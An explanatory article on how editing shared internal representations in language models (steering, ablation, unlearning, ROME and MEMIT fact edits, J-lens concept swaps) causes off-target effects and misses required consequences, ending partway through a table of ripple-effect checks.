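# Side effects of editing internal representations that many computations share

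## Shared representations and the ways of changing them

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It represents a concept such as "basketball" or "French" as a pattern of numbers, and many later parts of the computation can depend on the same pattern. Developers and researchers change these patterns, for instance to correct a fact or remove dangerous knowledge. Because other computations depend on the same numbers, the change can alter behaviour that nobody meant to affect. It can also fail to alter related behaviour that should have changed.

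### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. A model's activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each text, while its weights are the numbers that training fixed, which stay the same from one text to the next.

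Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to the current one, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) then combine and enrich that information within each position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes roughly this division of labour. Both parts add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. This vector is called the residual stream. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that, at any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of every component so far. If layer 9 needs something that layer 3 computes, the result has to travel in the stream, where every other layer after layer 3 can also read it.

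An MLP neuron has a fixed list of weights, r, as long as the stream vector h. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the dot product r · h. It then passes this number through a nonlinear function and writes the result back into the stream along another fixed vector. The neuron therefore responds to one direction in the stream and is unaffected by anything at right angles to it. Attention heads do much the same with matrices, so they respond to several directions at once. Any component or later computation whose output depends on a given direction is a reader of that direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts about 630 million possible writer–reader pairs in GPT-2 small. How strongly the writer in a pair can influence the reader depends on how well the vector it writes lines up with the vector the reader responds to.

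### More concepts than dimensions

A direction here is a vector in this space that stands for a concept or behaviour. The more of it the stream contains, the more strongly the concept is present. This definition is an approximation, because a single direction can't represent some concepts fully. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes days and months that lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and a circle takes two dimensions.

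A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model trained on a large part of the internet presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can do this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It works because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because rare features are seldom active together. The drawback is that when one feature is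 active, components that read neighbouring features pick up a faint signal, as if those features were slightly active too.

Three concepts can share a plane if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one concept is present with strength 1, its own reader receives 1 and the other two receive −1/2. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, turns negative numbers into zero, so only the first reader's value remains. But if all three concepts are equally present, the vectors add up to zero, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no reader can then separate this state from one with no concept present. Overlap therefore causes little interference as long as the concepts rarely occur together. An intervention that adds one direction at every position of every text removes that condition.

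How far this idea applies to large models is uncertain, despite its popularity. Elhage and colleagues were unsure which of their findings from toy networks would generalise, and the evidence from full-size models is still mostly indirect.

### Why many circuits may share one direction

Representations of different concepts can overlap. There is also reason to think that training leads many computations to use the same representation of a single concept. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued this in 2026 in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

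His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model completes with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the stream comes to contain the information that the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one was "Michael". The MLPs act more or less as a database, with this combination as the key, and they write "basketball" into the stream, along with "Chicago" and whatever else the model has stored about him. All of this happens at the name, before "sport" has appeared, and the model retrieves the one item it needs only at "of".

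A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. The circuit that writes "basketball" cannot tailor it to a single use. A news story about Michael Jordan makes mentions of basketball stadiums more likely, and stories about other basketball players do the same. If the lookup for each player represented "basketball" differently, every later circuit would need a separate reader for each player. It is simpler for all of them to write and read one consistent direction. Nanda compares this to good software, whose modules connect through clear, fixed interfaces.

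He also guesses at how training might lead the circuits to use the same direction. It hardly matters which direction represents basketball, as long as all the circuits use the same one. Each training example uses only a few of them and may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction. But the part of each update that points towards *saying* "basketball" recurs across examples and adds up, while the rest cancels out.

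This argument rests on plausibility, and Nanda grants that a model could be organised in other ways. But experiments support it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that J-lens vectors connect with a model's weights more broadly than other directions do. A J-lens vector is a direction belonging to one vocabulary token, found by averaging how activations affect the model's present and future outputs. A representation that many computations read for different tasks is a shared representation, or hub.

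As an exception, Nanda notes that two circuits may not use the shared direction if one only ever reads "basketball" when the other has produced it. Editing the shared direction would then miss their separate representation of "basketball".

### Four ways to change a model

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's weights or activations that someone makes in order to change its behaviour.

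A weight edit alters a small, chosen set of weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Edits to facts usually target the MLPs, where the lookup seems to happen. For example, an editor can change the weights so that the key "Michael Jordan" retrieves a different sport. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for locating and editing facts, builds on the same picture of modules that read from and write to the residual stream. Every later run uses the altered weights, whatever the prompt, until somebody restores the old ones.

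Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a common recipe. The operator averages the residual-stream vectors at some layer separately for texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, then subtracts one average from the other. The operator then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the stream at that layer. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation, often to see what depends on it. Both interventions end when the operator switches them off, but any text the model produced in the meantime stays in the conversation and continues to influence what follows.

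Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer specifies a forget set, the data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Most methods then adjust the weights by further training. The removal is supposed to be permanent, even if someone with a copy of the model tries to recover the knowledge. Steering cannot offer this permanence because, as Shi and colleagues note, an intervention at run time leaves the trained weights intact, which limits any claim that the knowledge is gone for someone with access to the weights.

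Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples. An optimisation algorithm makes many small adjustments, often in every layer, that render the examples more probable. Here the developer chooses the examples and nobody chooses the directions, so it can be hard to say afterwards which representations moved. The change lasts until further training overwrites it. (The border with unlearning is blurred: a good deal of unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual objective.)

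### Two causes of side effects

Suppose an editor has changed Jordan's sport to tennis, and the model now completes Nanda's sentence accordingly. Its answer to what Jordan needs to bring to work should then include a racket. This is a required consequence, a change that should follow for the edit to be consistent. If the model now also gives LeBron James's sport as tennis, that is an off-target effect, a change the edit was not meant to cause. An edit can miss required consequences, cause off-target effects, or both. Papers on editing often use "ripple effects" for the spread of an edit to related knowledge. The term is used for both required consequences and off-target effects, so readers have to check which one a paper measures.

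Off-target effects have two different causes. The first is that many computations use the same concept, so even an edit that changes only that concept can have side effects. For example, suppressing the "basketball" direction to change an answer about sport also removes it from the circuit that predicts the names of stadiums. The second is that two different concepts can have overlapping directions. If the "basketball" direction overlaps with one for a concept unrelated to sport, suppressing it can also affect the computations that use the other direction. Writers on the subject use "entanglement" for the degree to which two concepts, behaviours or bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model, and the term covers both cases.

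An editor can in principle change the direction of an edit to avoid affecting a second task whose direction only overlaps with the first. When both tasks use the same direction, this can't separate them, and the editor can only restrict the places or the texts in which the edit applies. Some of the changes in other tasks may also be required consequences of the edit, and suppressing those would make the edit worse.

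### The first-order rule

How much does a given reader move? Take a reader with weight vector r and a residual stream h, and add a times v to the stream. The reader's input becomes

r · (h + a v) = r · h + a (r · v)

so it changes by a (r · v). The original stream h has dropped out of the change, which means that, as far as the reader's input goes, the effect is the same on every text. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from this quantity. For every meaningful direction other than the target they take its dot product with the difference between the new and the old activation, and they define collateral damage as the average of the squares.

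An example with two readers in a plane shows the problem. Let the target reader have weights t = (0.8, 0.6) and another reader have weights o = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. The obvious way to move the target's output is to add the target's own direction, so v = t and a = 1.

- The target moves by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.
- The other reader moves by 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

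An edit aimed directly at one reader affects the other, o, almost as much. Reducing the edit strength a does not help, because halving it halves both effects and leaves their ratio unchanged. The arithmetic does not show the cause either, since o might read the same concept or a related one.

Most pairs of directions in a real model lie much further apart. Wang calculates that the squared cosine between randomly oriented directions averages 1/d in d dimensions, so a typical overlap in GPT-2 small, with its 768 dimensions, is about 0.036. If 7,680 directions of length 1 share those dimensions, a classical bound that Shi and colleagues review requires at least one pair to overlap by 0.034 or more. By a companion bound, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up, on average, to at least 9, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. A push along one concept can therefore cause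 more total disturbance elsewhere than at its target, although each of the other directions is disturbed only slightly.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is exact for a reader's input, but the effect on its output also depends on the original stream, because the output passes through a nonlinear function. Suppose the second reader above uses ReLU. If its input on some text is −2, the edit raises it to −1.04, and the output is zero before and after, so there is no side effect. If its input on another text is −0.5, the edit raises it to 0.46, and the neuron starts writing into the stream. This shifts the input of every later layer that reads the direction the neuron writes in.

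For a small enough change, hardly any neuron crosses such a threshold, and the rest of the network behaves as a linear map. Its matrix is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each later number changes with each earlier one. This is why Gurnee and colleagues describe the effects of *small* perturbations as linear to first order. As the change grows, more neurons cross their thresholds and the linear approximation becomes less accurate.

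Normalisation makes matters worse at high steering strengths. Models rescale the stream to a standard size before each component reads it, so a very large added vector leaves little of anything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as steering strength goes to infinity, the output approaches whatever the normalised steering vector alone would produce, regardless of the prompt. In their tests on eleven language models, the probabilities of most words related to the steered concept rose, peaked and then fell as the strength increased, whereas the linear rule predicts endless growth. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same pattern for personality traits and other behaviours, while the coherence of the text declined throughout.

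Very small changes can also mislead, in the opposite direction. According to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), the residual stream of a trained model divides into regions within which a small change barely affects the output. At the boundaries between regions, an equally small change affects it a great deal. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) nudged the stream at an early layer of six models and measured the response near the end. Small nudges had little effect, but beyond a certain size the response rose sharply. This happened at smaller sizes along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth than along mixtures of two such directions. If models damp small disturbances that match no concept, the thinly spread overlaps described above should do less harm than the sum of 9 suggests.

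This damping may offer only a little protection. The two researchers fitted an exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean no preference for concept directions. For two equally sensitive concepts, this means that an even mixture has to go only about 5 per cent further than either concept alone. The damping also stops at the edge of the stable region, and a stronger edit enlarges every overlap by the same factor.

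## Testing whether many computations use a representation

Nanda's argument suggests that shared directions are likely in general, but anyone editing a particular direction needs to know which computations read it. Researchers first looked for sharing among components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for two tasks in a medium-sized version of GPT-2. One task was to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The other was to read a list of coloured objects and name the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. Adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the name circuit raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent.

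Even if many computations use the same head, they may not use the same concept. A head that copies words forward will copy "Mary" and "orange" equally well, but an edit to the concept "orange" need not affect names. To find which computations use a concept, one has to change the concept itself and see which answers change accordingly. The most complete set of such tests is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's 2025 models.

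### The Jacobian lens

The tests use J-lens vectors, which come from a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t shifts the final layer's stream at that position and at every later one, t′, and the Jacobian ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) gives the size and direction of the shift. On a single text, the Jacobian mixes the model's general use of a concept with whatever that text happens to require. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and a thousand texts:

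J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

A model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying the final stream by its unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product W J(ℓ) also has one row per token, and these rows are the J-lens vectors for layer ℓ. A small push along the row for "France" raises the score of "France", now or later in the text, more on average than an equal push in any other direction.

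Taking the dot product of every row with the actual stream and sorting the results gives a readout, which is a list of words the model is disposed to output, though it may never output them. For instance, when Sonnet 4.5 computes how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, "spider" appears in the readout although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could combine to form almost any activation. But only about 25 are noticeably active at a time. The team therefore defines the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. The readouts make sense only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network, which the team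 calls the workspace layers. The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which a "global workspace" makes information available to many brain processes at once.

Having one vector per token is also the method's main limitation. In Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, Nanda points out that many models split a number like 22 into separate digits, although they probably have a direction for twenty-two. The words "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien" may each get their own vector. Many computations can use a concept that matches no single token without these tests detecting them.

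### One swap under many questions

To exchange France for China, the operator first works out how much of each J-lens vector the stream contains. Call the vectors v_F and v_C and the amounts c_F and c_C. The swap exchanges the two amounts, which comes to

h′ = h + (c_F − c_C)(v_C − v_F)

If the stream holds 3 units of France and 0.5 of China, it holds 0.5 of France and 3 of China after the swap. Most of the activation is orthogonal to both vectors and doesn't change. But by the first-order rule, the outputs of computations that read any concept overlapping with either country still change slightly.

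Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, at every token position and across a band of middle layers, to prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and Sonnet 4.5 answered with China's instead. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions per category and twelve pairs of concepts per question. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the step size. The method chooses the vector for "China" because it makes the model say "China". That alone wouldn't make the model answer "Beijing" to one question and "Asia" to another, so a success suggests that the computation behind the question used the swapped vector.

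The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the stream before any intervention. Countries scored highest and swapped most reliably, while number words scored lowest and swapped poorly. One reason is that, under the formula, the swap changes almost nothing if c_F is barely larger than c_C. But doubling the step fixed only some of the failures. The team offers two possible explanations for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, in which case editing these vectors should leave its arithmetic unchanged. Or the vectors may not line up with the model's own directions for small numbers, in which case many computations may use those directions without the test detecting it.

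A swap can also succeed because neighbouring directions interfere, which is not evidence of a shared representation. If the direction for France overlapped with the one for Paris, swapping France for China would push the model towards Beijing even if no computation looked up the capital from the country. The team checked for this with questions that have an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the web-spinning animal. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and such swaps worked in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained a little "8", swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers. The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

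They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space component of such a vector accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, yet swapping that component alone flipped the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder flipped it on 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. An edit that avoids the shared vector can therefore still affect the computations that use it.

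All these results depend on estimated vectors, and Nanda warns that errors in them matter more for interventions than for reading. In a readout, an error may add a few irrelevant words to a list. Suppose the estimated vector is v = u + e, where u is the model's real direction for the concept and e is the error. Projecting out v leaves part of u behind, and pushing harder along v to compensate also pushes harder along e. There is reason to expect sizeable errors, because Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that, for four open models, the averaged Jacobian looks quite different from the Jacobians of individual texts. Some off-target effects of an edit may therefore come from e, and those effects don't show which computations use u.

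### What the weights show

Swaps test only the questions that researchers think to ask. Examining the weights can fill some of this gap, because they are the same for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues fed J-lens vectors directly into the next layer's MLP and measured the gain, which is the length of the output divided by its length for random directions. The gain of J-lens vectors is about 1 near the start of the network and rises to roughly 10 in the workspace layers, while the gain of directions that individual MLP neurons write to stays near 1.

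A vector on its own is an artificial input, so the gain in real text may differ. We also can't tell from a gain of 10 how many neurons read the vector, since a few neurons with large weights could produce it. The team found broad connections between J-lens vectors and individual neurons, which makes that explanation less likely.

The team also looked for attention heads that relay J-lens vectors between token positions. They scored each head on how strongly it amplifies the vectors and how faithfully it copies them. In a faithful copy, the vector for "France" still resembles "France" more than other concepts. They call the top-scoring 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads". As a control, they applied the same random rotation to all the vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and looked for heads that relay the rotated vectors. The best heads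 for the rotated vectors scored much lower.

They then switched off the broadcast heads. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the 25 highest-ranked words in the readout remained, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

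Removing the broadcast heads did far more damage to the model's ability to report an implanted thought. In this experiment, the operator adds a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model reads a message saying that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations. The model then has to report the thought. Its success rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent without the broadcast heads, and switching off random heads caused no such drop. A test of next-token predictions alone would have made removing the broadcast heads look nearly harmless.

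Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are less sure that the vectors form one unified structure. In their part of Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, they note that the heads' scores are averages, so the heads may relay only some of the vectors, or relay them imperfectly. They also argue, more generally, that one should expect the J-lens to pick out vectors that can have large internal effects, so the finding that J-lens vectors are unusually influential may partly reflect how the team selected them.

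Ostrow and colleagues made this selection precise. They showed that, for a direction v of length 1, the length of J v is a product of three quantities:

|J v| = size of the response × consistency across positions × consistency across texts

The size is the average length of the resulting shift in the final layer. Each consistency lies between 0 and 1, and falls when the shifts at different positions, or in different texts, point different ways and cancel out. Every J-lens vector is a mixture of directions, and directions with a high product tend to dominate the mixture.

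Selection therefore probably accounts for some of the tenfold gain. The rotated control does not rule this out, because rotating the vectors also destroys their large effect on the output. But a large, consistent effect does not require many computations to read the vectors, since one strong pathway would be enough. Such an effect also does not explain why a single swap produces the right capital, language and continent. The swaps are better evidence of sharing than the weights are. Butlin and the other three likewise say that nobody could have predicted the range of effects from how the lens works.

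### Computations that carry on without it

If every computation that involves a language used the J-lens vector for that language, editing the vector would affect all of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with short passages that never name the language they are in. In one example, the passage was in Spanish, and they swapped the Spanish vector for the French one at the tokens of the accompanying question. Sonnet 4.5 then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked about the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta.

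But when asked to continue the passage, the model wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the team had inserted into the Spanish text. The same split appeared across eight passages, although the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in every task. So a concept's presence in the readout doesn't prove that the model uses it for the task at hand.

The swap covered only the question, so the model may have picked up the Spanish from the passage. A test on line lengths doesn't have this weakness. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. The team swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every token position. When asked for the length of a line, the model output 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it output S instead of F, but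 it still broke its lines at the same point.

This test has its own weakness because number words were absent from the readout when the model was only breaking lines, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. In the language test, the concept was present at the edited tokens, but the continuation still did not depend on it. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a model can use the same information through separate routes, only some of which pass through the shared vector.

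This limits both the damage an edit can do and what it can achieve. After the swap, the model reports that a passage is in French but continues it in Spanish. An edit meant to make the model treat the passage as French throughout would have fallen short, because the continuation should also have been in French.

The team also ablated the J-space as a whole. At each token position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. When the ablation covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. In a set of fourteen tasks, the ablation hardly affected sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice knowledge questions or finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries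 and sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no ablation.

It would have been hard to predict which tasks would be affected. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions about facts but fell on trivia questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The team attributes this to the written steps holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry.

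So changing a shared representation affects the computations that use it. Many computations that involve the same concept don't use it, and the concept's meaning is a poor guide to which ones do.

Some information seems to lie largely outside the J-space. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences in which the same two people swap roles, such as a doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor. A simple classifier could tell who had done what almost without error from the full residual stream, but it did worse from the J-space component than from a random subspace of the same size. Ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors specifically damaged the tracking of roles in only one of three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. In the other two, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the J-lens vectors seem to represent who is involved but not who does what to whom.

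*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model's decision to accept something lies entirely outside the J-space. Swapping only the J-space component of the relevant activation left the acceptance rate at 45 to 47 per cent, whether the component contained 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Swapping only the rest of the activation reduced the rate to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. A random change of the same size outside the J-space reduced it only to 35 per cent. The readout at that point contained relevant-looking words such as "but" and "incorrectly", yet they seem not to have influenced the decision.

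### Results in other models

Gurnee and colleagues ran these experiments on Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Nanda repeated some of them with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens they computed from only 25 texts. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak but positive effect. Swapping concepts across languages worked. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

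On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. One would expect this if the vector for France simply overlapped with the one for Paris. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included many such pairs. Unlike the comparison of depths in Sonnet 4.5, this replication doesn't rule out overlap.

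The three also found an example of the difference between reading and intervening. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences. Subtracting their vectors at a high strength made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Ablating them had little effect, as one would expect if the estimated vectors capture only part of what the model uses. (It is hard to rule out that the strong subtraction simply disrupted the model, as Nanda acknowledges.)

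In September, Wang and Reid (2026) reported a fuller replication in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They reran eleven groups of experiments on the same Qwen model, using a lens computed from a thousand texts. Swapping one concept across many questions succeeded in 42 per cent of the 192 trials, compared with 40 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Swapping an intermediate concept succeeded in 52 per cent of trials. The central result on sharing therefore holds in at least one model from another developer. But Qwen never successfully reported an injected thought, the ability that had declined most when Gurnee and colleagues switched off the broadcast heads.

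Wang and Reid also ran ablations with controls. When they removed the vector for the concept that a question was about, 72 per cent of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Removing the vector for an unrelated word changed none of them. When they removed the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed each activation, 64 per cent of the answers stayed correct, compared with 97 per cent when they removed ten random ones. The effect therefore depended on which vectors they removed. Most answers still stayed correct, either because the model had the concept in another form or because the ablation removed only part of it.

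They point out that the lens's readout omits information the model holds but is not currently using, because the Jacobian measures how the stream influences the output. Someone editing the model who doesn't find a concept in the readout therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks it, or that no later computation will use it.

Later computation can also undo an edit. Ouro-2.6B, another model that Wang and Reid tested, passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. Swaps succeeded in 38 per cent of trials when Wang and Reid applied them in each of the last three passes, but in only 21 per cent when they applied them in the second pass alone. In the failed trials, the new answer at first rose to near the top, and then the later passes restored the original answer from the unchanged text. Most models do not loop, but their later layers can also recompute a concept from the surrounding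 text, so a swap at a single layer can fail even though many computations read the vector.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) steered along a J-lens vector at ten layers at once and measured how strong the push had to be before a model changed its answer. Correct answers took a stronger push to change than wrong ones in all three models they tested. For trivia questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the average push at each layer was about 15 per cent of the residual stream's length when the answer was correct and 5 per cent when it was wrong. If a swap fails on a fact that the model knows well, the push may have been too weak, so it is worth trying several strengths before concluding that a computation does not read the vector.

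## Editing a fact and checking what changes with it

Swapping one concept for another in the residual stream affects every question that uses the concept. To correct a single fact, it seems safer to change only the lookup that retrieves the concept. If the MLPs work more or less as a database, an editor can change the entry that connects Michael Jordan with basketball and leave the "basketball" direction as it is. In practice, such edits usually leave many related facts out of date and still disturb unrelated facts.

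### Writing one fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts. They took 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, the middle-layer MLPs mattered much more than attention.

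The neurons of an MLP produce a list of numbers, and the layer multiplies this list by an output matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. ROME treats the list as a key, k, and the result W k as the value stored under it. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the key identifies Jordan and the value contains what this layer retrieves about him. The key varies a little with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over about 50 random openings to get k₀.

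An optimiser then finds the new value, v₀, by replacing the layer's output at "Jordan" with a trial vector and adjusting the vector until the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "tennis". A penalty on changes to how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a" should protect the rest of its knowledge about him.

Finally, the editor changes W so that k₀ retrieves v₀ and other keys retrieve nearly the same values as before. To do this, ROME minimises the sum of the squared changes over a large sample of keys from ordinary text. If K is the matrix with these keys as its columns, C = K Kᵀ records how strongly the text uses each direction in the space of keys. The solution is

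W′ = W + (v₀ − W k₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ · C⁻¹k₀)

The added matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of the vector v₀ − W k₀, and the key determines only which multiple.

### How much of the change reaches other keys

To find the amount for some other key k, multiply the added matrix by k:

change at k = (v₀ − W k₀) × (k · C⁻¹k₀) / (k₀ · C⁻¹k₀)

The fraction on the right is the spill. It equals 1 for Jordan's own key. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix and that the keys for Jordan and LeBron James both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. The numerator is then 0.3 and the denominator is 1, so the lookup for LeBron James receives 30 per cent of the change intended for Jordan. This need not alter any answer, because "basketball" may still score higher than "tennis", but it reduces the margin between them.

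ROME uses the matrix C to reduce the spill. Suppose k₀ = (√0.65, √0.35) and k = (√0.65, −√0.35), whose cosine is again 0.3. They share their first component, perhaps because both men are athletes. If the mean square of that component across the sampled keys is twice that of the other, C has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and the spill falls from 30 to about −4 per cent. If it is four times as large, the spill is −37 per cent, which is larger in size than with no correction and in the opposite direction. ROME keeps the total disturbance small, but it doesn't guarantee a small disturbance for any particular key.

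The key identifies the subject but contains little about the question, because the model computes it at the name, often before processing the words that specify what is being asked. The edit therefore applies in full to questions about Jordan's mother or birthplace, which use the same lookup. Only the penalty on v₀ and the selectivity of later layers protect those answers.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. Neighbouring subjects share the old answer and should keep it. For these, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false statements just as reliably but reduced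 the figure for neighbouring subjects to 40.4 per cent.

The edits worked in only one direction. An edit that makes the model describe the Space Needle as another city's landmark doesn't change its output when it is asked for that city's landmark. Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits.

### Writing thousands of facts

An extension called MEMIT inserts many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, both methods pursue the same objective. ROME forces the new key to retrieve exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error on the new facts if that protects the old ones. Its change to the matrix is

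Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, and the columns of R are the changes their values need. C₀ has the same role as C, but it is scaled by a number that sets how much weight the old knowledge gets.

With a single fact, this formula gives the edited key a share s / (1 + s) of the change it needs, where s = k₀ · C₀⁻¹k₀. Every other key's share shrinks by the same factor, so the spill relative to the intended change is the same as under ROME. MEMIT's advantage over ROME appears with large batches, because all the new keys enter the same inverse, which lets the method account for how they interfere with one another. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters).

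After researchers made 10,000 counterfactual edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 per cent of cases, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. When they inserted the same facts one after another with ROME, both scores ended up near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between two answers. The sport an athlete plays was among the harder facts to change with every method they tried.

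### Six checks on one edit

Testing only the edited fact and its neighbours misses most of what should follow from an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) present a fuller list of checks and a benchmark called RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One example edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
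|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Composition I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's is now among them |
| Composition II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now among them |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now among them |
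| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
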